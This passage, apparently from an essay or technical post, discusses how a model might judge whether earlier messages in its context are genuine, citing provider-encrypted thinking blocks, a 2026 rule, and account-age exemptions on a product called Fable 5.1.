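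Such a message would be better evidence if nobody but the provider could produce it and the model had learned this in training. Claude's thinking blocks come close, since a developer cannot write the encrypted reasoning inside them. A model that knew about the 2026 rule and could recognise a genuine block in its context would have some reason to believe that the developer had not altered the earlier messages. But it would also need to know that the rule applied to this conversation. On Fable 5.1, for example, accounts created before 31 August 2026 are exempt by default, and the model can learn the account's age only from what the developer or Anthropic tells it.
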